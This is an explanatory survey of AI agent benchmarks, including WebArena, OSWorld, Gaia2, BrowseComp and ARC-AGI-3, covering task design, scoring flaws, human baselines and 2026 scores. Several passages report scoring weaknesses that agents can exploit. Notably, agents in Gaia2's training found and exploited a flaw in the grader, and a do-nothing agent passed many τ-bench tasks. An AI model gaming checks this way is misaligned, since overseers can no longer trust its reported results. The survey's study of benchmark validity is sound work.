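BEARCUBS, from Yixiao Song and colleagues in 2025, has 111 questions with short answers. Many of them require an agent to watch a video, play a browser game or move through a 3D scene, so text search alone isn't enough. People answered 84.7% correctly, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, answered 23.4%. Song's team planned to replace questions when pages changed or answers leaked. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different years are then based on slightly different questions.

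Without shared upkeep, each company tends to repair a live benchmark in its own way. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, and Steel, a company that runs a public hub of benchmark results, lists scores on it as high as 98.5%. The listed systems were not all tested on the same tasks or marked in the same way. One company removed 41 tasks as invalid or blocked by logins. Another reported 86.2%, but scored 79.0% when an AI model did the marking. The 56% listed for an early Anthropic agent comes from a sample of 50 tasks.

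*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the 2025 checklist study, advises builders to freeze the whole environment at release and not to rely on websites that change. Followed strictly, this advice would rule out GAIA, AssistantBench and BEARCUBS. It seems too strict for testing whether an assistant copes with the web as it is today, but a live-web score needs a date and a list of any tasks left out.

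### Copied websites

*WebArena* (2023) is the best-known test on copied sites. Its 812 tasks take place on working versions of an online shop, a Reddit-like forum, the software-development site GitLab and a shop owner's management pages. The AI can also use a map and a few other tools. Researchers run all of this on their own machines.

One task tells the agent to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". A run goes like this:

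1. The researcher starts the forum from a saved state, with the agent already logged in.
2. The agent receives the instruction and a description of the page, such as a text outline of its links, buttons and fields.
3. It has to work out that the question belongs in the forum's New York section, open that section, fill in a new post and submit it.
4. When the agent stops, a program finds the newest post. It checks that the post's address contains "/f/nyc" and that the text contains "a car in NYC".

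The agent passes if both checks succeed, whatever steps it took. Posting "Should I bring my car to New York?" in the right section would do what most people want, but the agent would fail because the post lacks the required phrase. A post that included the phrase followed by a paragraph of insults would pass. The program also doesn't check for other changes, such as a deleted post elsewhere on the forum.

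GPT-4 completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks and people completed 78.24%. People sometimes fail because they misread instructions or stop too early, so their score isn't enough to conclude, as *WebATLAS* (2025) does, that many of the tasks are impossible. *OSWorld* (2024) adds to the doubt by reporting that people completed 88% of a set of web tasks that appears to be WebArena. The initial gap between people and GPT-4 was therefore about 64 or 74 points, depending on which human score is used.

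Some tasks did need repair. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a release from the software company ServiceNow. Its tasks and reference answers have been audited, and its checks always give the same verdict on the same result. Other researchers use WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks. People scored 78% on a different set from either of these, so comparisons with that figure are only approximate.

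WebArena's design illustrates the risk of learning a copy's quirks. *WebOperator* (2025) reports that its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, filled in with different names, dates and products. Each template therefore yields more than three tasks on average, all on the same few sites. Teaching an agent where one shop keeps its order history can help it on many of these tasks but may not help it on another shop's site. Mind2Web, which has 2,000 tasks recorded on 137 real websites, is a better test of whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar pages.

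VisualWebArena (Jing Yu Koh and colleagues, 2024) adds pictures. Its 910 tasks use a shop, a forum and a site of classified advertisements. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent gets a screenshot and a text outline of each page and has to connect the two, for example to find the listing that matches a photograph. Tasks are again scored by checking the answer or the state of the site. People completed 88.7% of the tasks and the best GPT-4 agent about 16%.

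Benchmark builders can also invent websites instead of copying them. WebGames, released by the company Convergence AI in 2025, consists of more than 50 small browser challenges that test actions such as dragging an object or clicking a moving target. Solving a challenge reveals a password, so scoring only requires comparing two strings. People solved 95.7% of the challenges, and the best model solved 43.1%. The challenges show clearly which movements an agent can't make, but few people need an assistant to play them, so a good score is weaker evidence that an agent can do useful work than a good WebArena score is.

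### A whole computer

OSWorld gives the agent a desktop computer, which it operates with a mouse and keyboard as a person would. Its 369 main tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux system. They involve programs such as LibreOffice for documents and spreadsheets, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program and the image editor GIMP (*Agent S*, 2024). Some tasks use several programs, as office work often does.

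The makers wrote some tasks themselves and took others from forums, tutorials and guides. *AgentStore* (2024) notes that each task comes with a written instruction and a hand-made scoring script. A script might open the spreadsheet the agent saved and compare its cells with the expected values. The benchmark has 134 checking functions, because a program can't inspect a photo edit the same way as an email setting. Tasks can begin halfway, with a file already open, which is closer to how people ask for help.

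Computer science students completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, while the best model at launch completed 12.24%. The students had basic software skills but had not used the programs before. A system that outperforms them is therefore better than a capable beginner, but not necessarily better than an accountant who has used spreadsheets for ten years.

### When the scoring program is wrong

These settings allow more realistic tasks than GAIA's, but their scoring programs are harder to get right. The checklist study examined 17 widely used agent benchmarks and assessed ten of them in detail, including GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. It produced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts.

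- **Task validity** means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Impossible tasks and shortcuts both break this.
- **Outcome validity** means that the scoring program reports success if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
- **Reporting** covers what the makers tell users, such as known faults, statistical uncertainty and how to interpret a score.

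Seven of the ten benchmarks had task-validity problems, seven had outcome-validity problems, and all ten had reporting problems. The most striking case was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the scoring program counts these as passed if the database is unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

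WebArena's faults are smaller. For some answers it checks only whether the expected words appear, so an agent can add irrelevant or contradictory material and still be marked correct. For others it uses a language model to grade the answer, and the model accepts an empty reply when the correct response is that the task can't be done. According to the study, these faults inflate scores by a total of 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

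*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the study, describes a WebArena task that asked how long a route would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53, and WebArena marked it correct. A simple numerical comparison would have caught the error. Language-model judges are most useful for free text, where many wordings are acceptable, and benchmark builders should avoid them when the answer is a number.

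OSWorld's desktop stays the same, but some of its tasks open real websites in Chrome. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks that researchers examined. One scoring script looked for a part of a page labelled "search-date", which the site's owner had since removed, so the script failed agents that had done the task correctly.

The study reports that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. This is the largest drop the fault could cause, because 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken. Over all 369 tasks, those 13 could lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points. The fault therefore matters a great deal for claims about browsing, but much less for OSWorld's overall ranking.

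### Gaia2: a world that changes while the agent works

In all the copied settings so far, almost nothing happens unless the agent acts. In real life, a friend may reply halfway through a task, or a taxi driver may cancel. Meta released Gaia2 in September 2025 to test agents in settings that change while they work. Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom, who had worked on GAIA, helped make Gaia2 and kept the principle that tasks should be simple for people and hard for current AI.

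Gaia2 takes place in a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs. The agent uses 101 software commands instead of a screen, such as one that sends a message and another that searches the contacts. The phone comes in ten versions, each with an invented owner and a matching history of messages and appointments. Each version holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so an agent has to search for what it needs.

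*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios. People wrote 800 of them, 160 for each of five abilities. The other 320 reuse a selection of those scenarios but add either faults and distractions or apps that the agent can reach only through other agents. The table gives an example of each and the first scores, in percent, of two leading models.

| Ability | Example | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking |
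|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 79.6 | 60.6 |
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger | 69.2 | 62.1 |
| Ambiguity | Book yoga at 6 p.m. on six days, and ask if there is a conflict | 51.9 | 27.3 |
| Adaptability | Arrange to view a property with a friend, and change the plan if the friend suggests another time | 40.4 | 42.1 |
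| Time | Ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody replies in three minutes | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Noise | Do an existing task while tools fail and irrelevant messages arrive | 35.4 | 31.2 |
| Agent2Agent | Do an existing task by messaging other agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 32.5 |
| Average | | 42.1 | 37.8 |

"High" is GPT-5's longest reasoning setting. Both models did best at search and execution, which older benchmarks already tested, and much worse when the situation changed or the request was unclear. A single average doesn't show these differences. GPT-5 led overall but scored lower than Claude in three of the seven rows.

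#### How Gaia2 checks an action

*ARE* (2025), Meta's paper on the software behind Gaia2, separates read actions from write actions. A read action looks something up without changing the phone, so the agent can take any number of them. A write action, such as sending an email or ordering a cab, changes something. For each scenario, a person records the smallest set of write actions that completes it, and a program compares the agent's write actions with that record.

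In the cab scenario, the record would contain one message to each colleague, followed by a cab order. The program first counts how often the agent used each write command, and fails the agent if it sent even one extra message. It then pairs each recorded action with one of the agent's. Details such as the recipient must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is equivalent. The program also checks that the agent sent the messages first and ordered the cab about three minutes later.

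This is stricter than checking only the final state of the phone. If an agent puts an appointment on the wrong day and then corrects it, the agent can still fail even though the calendar ends up right. Meta wanted to distinguish corrected mistakes from correct first attempts for safety reasons, which makes sense for a payment or an email that can't be undone but seems harsh for a calendar entry. An agent also fails if it uses the Messages app where the record has Chats, so the scenario's writer has to make the user's preference clear.

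Meta tested the program on 450 attempts that people had already marked. It agreed with them 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. When a language model did all the marking, agreement fell to 72%, and only 53% of the attempts it passed were correct. Both methods used the same language model, so the improvement came from giving it only the loosely worded parts to judge. Agents still found and exploited a weakness in the program during training, and Meta then added a check that their messages made sense.

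The scenarios went through a stricter version of GAIA's double-checking. One person wrote a scenario and its solution, two others solved it without seeing that solution, and a fourth compared the three solutions. The team also ran AI models on the scenarios, since one that the models always solved was probably too easy and one that they never solved was probably broken. These runs caught faulty scenarios that people had missed. The team thereby tuned the difficulty to the models of 2025, which partly explains the low scores.

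#### Why GPT-5 scored zero on Time

Gaia2's clock keeps running while a model thinks. GPT-5 at its high setting reasoned for so long that it missed every deadline, and its Time score was 0%. When the researchers made each action take one simulated second instead, that score rose to 34.4%, which would lift GPT-5's average from 42% to about 47%. The Time score of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

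Most of GPT-5's failures remained even then. The harness may cause some of them because it allows only one command per step. Froger and colleagues found that letting models issue several commands at once saved time but didn't improve scores. But they say that some Time scenarios need several actions within a narrow window, which the standard harness can't fully handle. A perfect Time score may therefore be impossible with it.

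#### The missing human baseline

Froger and colleagues say that an average human annotator can solve every Gaia2 task, but they don't report a human success rate, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no row for people. It is reasonable to believe that people outperformed models on Gaia2 in 2025, but without a measured human score, the size of the gap is unknown.

The belief has the least support for the Time scenarios. People were slower than every model, partly because they had to click through Meta's own interface. GPT-5 was faster than people but still missed its deadlines. People may well be able to work out what to do in these scenarios, but it isn't clear that they could meet the same deadlines.

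### BrowseComp: questions that people can't answer either

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, keeps GAIA's short answers and live web but drops the requirement that people find the questions easy. One of its 1,266 questions asks which teams played in a soccer match from 1990 to 1994 that had a Brazilian referee, two yellow cards for each team, and four substitutions, one of them for an injury in the first 25 minutes. Finding the match could mean reading hundreds of match reports, but anyone who is given the right one can check the details in a few minutes.

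The question writers started from a fact and described it through clues that are hard to search for. They kept questions that OpenAI's models of the time couldn't answer and whose answers didn't show up in a few simple searches. OpenAI then asked people from the same group to try, without AI help, 1,255 questions they had not written. They gave up on 71% after about two hours. Of the 367 answers they gave, 317 matched the reference answers, so they got about 25% of all the questions right. Deep Research, OpenAI's browsing agent, scored 51.5%.

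The best model was already well ahead of people when BrowseComp came out. This is not a flaw in itself, because BrowseComp tests persistence in searching, and human patience is a poor upper limit for that. The benchmark leaves plenty of room to compare strong agents, but it lacks several things that GAIA's design provides.

Most importantly, a benchmark needs evidence that each question is fair. GAIA's two checkers provided this evidence, but on BrowseComp nobody except the writer confirmed most of the answers. Writers worked backwards from a known fact, so they could be sure that their answer fitted the clues but not that it was the only one that did. A question about a soccer match, for example, might also fit another match. In the 50 cases where people gave a different answer from the recorded one, they may have been wrong or may have found a second correct answer.

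Failures also become harder to interpret, because most people couldn't find the soccer match either. Careful people score 92% on GAIA, but nobody knows whether 93% on BrowseComp is close to the highest score that an honest search can reach. Leaked answers, which a later section covers, make this even harder to judge.

### Scores in 2026

The table compares the human baselines with the best model scores at launch and the best later ones. All figures are percentages.

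| Benchmark | People | Best model at launch | Best later score | Above people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 78.2 | 14.4 | 74.3 (July 2026) | No |
| OSWorld | 72.4 | 12.2 | 90.2 (July 2026) | Yes |
| Gaia2 | Not measured | 42.1 | 42.1 (still top in June 2026) | Unknown |
| BrowseComp | About 25 | 51.5 | 93.3 (June 2026) | Yes, since launch |

The OSWorld result comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results on a repaired version of the tasks. An agent from Simular was the first to pass the human score, in December 2025, with 72.6%, a lead of about one task in 369. It made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. In February 2026 an agent from Lenovo reached 74.5% without choosing among multiple attempts. The agent that scored 90.2% is from Intelligence Indeed and can also write code to control the computer. Claude Fable 5, working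 only through the screen, scored 86.0% in August.

These results are far enough above the students' 72% that it is hard to doubt AI has passed them, but the margin is uncertain because the students took the original test in 2024, and repairing its faulty checks would probably have raised their score too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, and took about 40 minutes per task. The score includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without the internet, which avoids the problem of broken websites. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison.

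On BrowseComp, the same page gives GPT-6 Astra 91.5%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has the highest score in the table. R&D World (2026) lists it at 93.3% with several copies of the model working together and 88.0% with one working alone, so the harness adds about five points.

The best WebArena result that Steel tracked is 74.3%, from an agent called WebTactix. That is four points below the original human baseline and about 14 below the 88% that *OSWorld* reports. WebTactix runs on DeepSeek v3.2, which was not among the strongest models of mid-2026, so the remaining gap may reflect who submits results more than what AI can do. Published summaries also go out of date quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, still puts the best WebArena agents at 35% to 45%.

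The same caution applies even more to Gaia2, whose 42% reflects what GPT-5 could do in 2025. As of June 2026, its leaderboard had no entry later than September 2025. The best OSWorld agents were scoring in the 60s around that time and have since gained more than 20 points.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes BrowseComp and OSWorld 2.0 but not AssistantBench, BEARCUBS, VisualWebArena or WebGames. On BEARCUBS, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had already reached 65.8% in 2025, narrowing the gap with humans from 61 points to 19 within months. The scores published with the other three benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025, too long ago to show how well agents perform in late 2026.

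## Puzzles and games that give no instructions

Most of the tests described so far assume that the test-taker can read English and knows roughly what a shop, a calendar or a forum is. François Chollet's ARC tests leave out language and learned facts, so success depends on adapting to something new.

### What the puzzles assume

Even a puzzle without words requires some prior knowledge. Chollet's puzzles draw on the early sense of objects, number and geometry that psychologists call core knowledge priors. Someone with a sense of objects sees a patch of touching red squares as one thing, and expects it to stay the same thing when it moves or passes behind something else. A sense of number is enough to count a few shapes or see which group is larger. Basic geometry covers symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside.

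The newest ARC tests are games, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by their designers at the ARC Prize Foundation, sets out the rules for designing them. The rules allow simple physics, such as falling and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They ban numerals, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

### A grid puzzle, step by step

In ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids, each grid has at most 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. Here is a puzzle invented for illustration, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

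```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test

. R R . .          G G . . .          B . . . B          G . G . G
. R . . .  →  R    . . B B .  →  B    . . R R .  →  R    . . . . .  →  ?
. . . . B          . . B B .          B . R . B          G . B B .
```

After the first example, a solver might guess that the answer is always red or always the colour nearest the top left corner. The second example rules out both. The rule "the most common colour" fits the first two examples but fails on the third, where blue has four squares and red has three. The colour of the largest connected shape fits all three, so the answer to the test is blue.

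Solving this takes a sense of objects and of size, and a willingness to drop a rule when it fails.

The first programs to make headway used brute-force program search. Such a program tries combinations of hand-written operations, such as finding the largest shape or rotating the grid, until one combination turns every example input into its output. It then applies that combination to the test grid. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles this way, and the method remained the usual approach for about three years. In 2024, a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its internal settings on a puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then became the first general-purpose language models to make real progress.

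### Longer rules in ARC-AGI-2

Program search works best when the right program is short. A library of 100 operations allows 100 one-step programs and 10,000 two-step programs, but ten billion five-step programs. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, still uses grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. Its puzzles require the solver to apply several rules in sequence, or to treat a shape as a symbol for something else. A harder version of the invented puzzle might include a strip along one edge that pairs each colour with another, and the answer would be the colour paired with that of the largest shape.

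The new puzzles were also harder for people, who took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. People could still solve all of them without training, according to the foundation's human study, reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best of the 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

Longer rules made program search less effective, but it could still solve some puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 system with no neural network that uses built-in core knowledge to search for short programs. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (16 out of 120), using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

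Large models have since come close to perfect scores on both grid tests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also runs an annual competition for open-source programs that must run offline with limited computing power. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the competition results of 4 December, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. ARC Prize suspects that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles explains part of the rise in scores. A later section examines this possibility.

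### ARC-AGI-3: games without rules

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player has to find the evidence that a grid puzzle would give all at once. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, and a model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The picture changes only when the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

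The game tu93, a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, illustrates the four abilities the designers want to test. A player first has to try the keys and watch what happens (exploration). It then has to use the results to work out how the game behaves, including how the patrols move, so that it can predict what comes next (modelling). It also has to work out what counts as winning, since nobody has told it (goal-setting). Finally, it has to find a route, and change it if a patrol turns up in an unexpected place (planning and execution).

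Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To make sure players couldn't win by luck, the designers ran programs that chose actions at random for up to a million steps and required that these programs never beat a level after the first. The requirement is less strict for first levels. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

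They also tried to stop players from reusing in one game what they had learned in another. For a given pair of games, they checked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation never counts these towards official scores because they are easier than the others and developers can build the answers into their systems. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. The foundation uses 55 hidden games, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition. Zeng, Wang and colleagues note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games but 7.78% on the semi-private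 ones.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs to finish a task, compared with people meeting it for the first time. For each level that the AI completes, the score is

score = [ min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*) ]²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people. Reasoning and the use of tools between moves don't count as actions.

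If people typically need 10 actions, the formula gives:

| AI's actions | Human ÷ AI | Score without squaring | Score with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10% | 1% |

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

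(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 15%.

The total score is the average over all games.

The cap of 1.15 dates from the version of the paper published on 20 April 2026. A cap of 1 would give no credit for beating people. With no cap, an AI that found a two-action trick for a 20-action level could distort the score for the whole game. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that finishes three levels out of five can't get more than 40%.

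The published rules contain two inconsistencies. The designers say a level can earn at most 115%, but their formula squares the capped ratio, which allows 132%. They also require at least six levels per game but use five in their calculation. Neither inconsistency matters much because each game's score is capped. In September 2026 the foundation still described the human baseline as a median, so that part of the rule had apparently not changed.

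#### Why the penalty is squared

Without squaring, an AI that needed twice as many actions as people would get half marks, which the designers thought too generous. They wanted to separate near-human play from wasteful play, and especially to penalise systems that try everything. One such system, from a group called Tufa Labs, won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. The best language model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%, though on a different and larger set of games.

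Critics said at launch that the scoring was convoluted and that a test of agents should let them use ordinary tools. The score is easy to misread. A system that finished every level of every game in twice the usual number of actions would score 25%, and many readers would conclude that it had solved a quarter of the games. Publishing the share of levels completed next to the score would prevent this.

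Counting only actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best result in the foundation's standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. But researchers can count actions the same way for people and machines.

A less obvious problem is the limit on official runs. To save money, the foundation stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 would therefore get zero in an official run, not the 1% in the table. The AI loses at most 4% on that level, but levels come in order, so an AI stopped on level 2 presumably never reaches level 3. The designers call the effect on scores negligible, which seems true only for the level where the AI is stopped.

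Suppose an AI matches people on level 1, takes six times as many actions as people on level 2 while it works out the game, and would then match them on the remaining three levels. The formula alone would give it 87%, but with the limit it gets 7%. Nobody has published how often this happens, but the limit would most penalize systems that learn slowly and then play well.

### Why models failed in spring 2026

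In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026, Greg Kamradt looked for the reasons GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, by his figures. His team wrote a correct strategy for each public game. They then had AI coding agents compare these strategies with the models' recorded reasoning from 160 runs and look for mistakes that recurred across games.

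The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that three patterns, including a failure to generalise, explained why both models stayed below 1%. The AI reviewers had written strategies to check against, so their findings are more believable than a model's unaided opinion. However, the recordings came from the public games, and the models may fail in other ways on the harder hidden games.

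An experiment with harnesses gives more direct evidence about the cause. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and send valid moves, since a change of harness was enough for it to succeed on TR87. Part of its trouble was probably memory. One screen has 4,096 squares, so 100 turns produce more than 400,000, and a model that tries to keep every recent screen soon runs out of room. The Duke harness let the model write code to look up what it needed from earlier turns. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish all six levels of the game cd82 once the harness kept its earlier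 reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The zero on BP35 shows that better access to earlier turns wasn't always enough.

### Scores from March to December 2026

The foundation's minimal standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The table tracks the leading scores on the semi-private games.

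| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 4 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

When ARC Prize announced the Opus 4.8 result in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it also reworded the standard instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. This gave later models a clearer hint about how to cope with the memory problem. Nobody has measured how much the new wording helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

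The December scores come from Faisal's news report, which also gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His figures for the foundation's second harness, which lets a model keep its hidden reasoning, match the foundation's own table, so the standard scores are easier to trust. The table lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, but that score is with the second harness, so it doesn't belong in the series above.

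The competition has a separate ranking for open-source systems that teams build specially for these games. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. No one has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### How GPT-6 Astra solved the games

ARC Prize studied recordings of Astra's games after its result in September. With the standard harness, Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured parts, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with the first number in each instruction standing for a colour. In another game, the notes gave the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

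More reasoning generally helped. Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum was also the cheapest of the six settings, perhaps because better play took fewer turns. But Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

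Once the leading models understood how a game worked, they usually played it about as efficiently as people. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish, and systems that try everything still do. With the second harness, Astra at its maximum setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

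If that pattern holds, the argument over squaring matters less than it seemed to in March. A model that either plays efficiently or gets stuck will score about the same with or without squaring, and its score will depend mainly on how many levels it finishes.

The foundation also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In tu93, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added one for the combat rules, one to model the moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to the cycle of exploring, modelling and planning that the designers had in mind. Comparing Astra with people here isn't fair, though, because the foundation's human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad.

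## Measuring how well people do

Most benchmarks have no human score, so nobody can calculate a human-model gap for them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers on language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and no baseline in 305. When researchers do test people, the result depends on which participants they choose, what they let participants do and how they combine the answers. For example, published human scores on ARC-AGI-1 range from 48% to 100% without any of them being wrong.

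### Whom to recruit, and how many

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to test skills that people mostly develop by adulthood and through schooling.

Few benchmark makers test anything close to a representative sample of people. *OSWorld* tested computer science students, and the ARC Prize Foundation tests whoever comes to its sessions. The choice of people may not matter much for abstract puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) found no clear link between success on its grid puzzles and a person's occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. It probably matters more for GAIA, whose tasks depend more on practice.

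In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to correct for narrow samples using a language model. They tell the model how often a known group answered a question correctly, describe that group and the world population, and ask it to estimate the world population's success rate. When they had it predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, the best version had low errors. But nobody has given these tests to a sample of the world population, so the worldwide estimates remain unchecked.

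To test a claim that AI can match specialists, a benchmark needs to measure how well specialists do. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in planning experiments, used 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task. They were each paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first.

The number of people matters more than the number of answers, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right too. For an average score *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

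1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) ÷ *N* ]

where *N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number each person gives, and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person. If the true score is 80%, 250 people answering one question each give a margin of about 5 points. If each person answers ten questions and *r* is 0.2, the same margin takes 700 answers from 70 people.

*PICon* (2026), which set a human baseline for AI systems that play the part of a person, used a looser rule. It recruited people in five waves and stopped at 63, once the averages no longer changed significantly between waves. This rule is weak because each new total included everyone from the previous one, so the two averages would have been similar anyway. Choosing the margin of error before recruiting is safer.

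### Pay, time, tools and practice

Pay and time affect how hard people try. In *H-ARC*, their study of ARC-AGI-1, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) warn that their average score might have been different if they had paid only for correct answers or imposed more time pressure. They regard the average as typical of internet workers paid at their rate, which is a narrower claim than one about human ability in general.

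Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. This has become harder now that those tools may include AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, two people attempted each task with help from Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agent they were compared with. On most tasks the agent scored below the better of the two people. This result shows what a skilled person can add to the model rather than how well people do alone.

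*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had a less clear rule about AI use. Its 424 online participants could use AI tools to search for information but could not rely on them exclusively, and the researchers disabled copy and paste. There is no way to tell how much of the human score came from AI. Anyone repeating GAIA's human test today would have the same problem, because ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

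The right amount of practice depends on what the test measures. ARC-AGI-3 measures how people learn an unfamiliar game, so a second try doesn't count. ARC Prize said in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* that it could not use its data from online players for official scores, because some of them might have played anonymously before logging in. It therefore planned a supervised study.

A practice game can also screen participants. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) had paid online participants play the public ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud. It excluded people who couldn't beat a practice game within ten minutes, and analysed only the 144 plays in which someone finished the game. This is reasonable for studying how people learn, but it can't give a success rate, because every play analysed ended in a win. The finding that people recovered from 916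 of 1,002 failed plans comes from these same winning plays.

### Which figure to report

An average estimates how a randomly chosen person will do, as does a median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme results. The best person's score, or the share of tasks that at least one or two people solved, shows whether people can do the tasks at all. With enough testers, that share can approach 100% even when most people fail. The table gives the chance that a task passes each rule when ten people try it independently.

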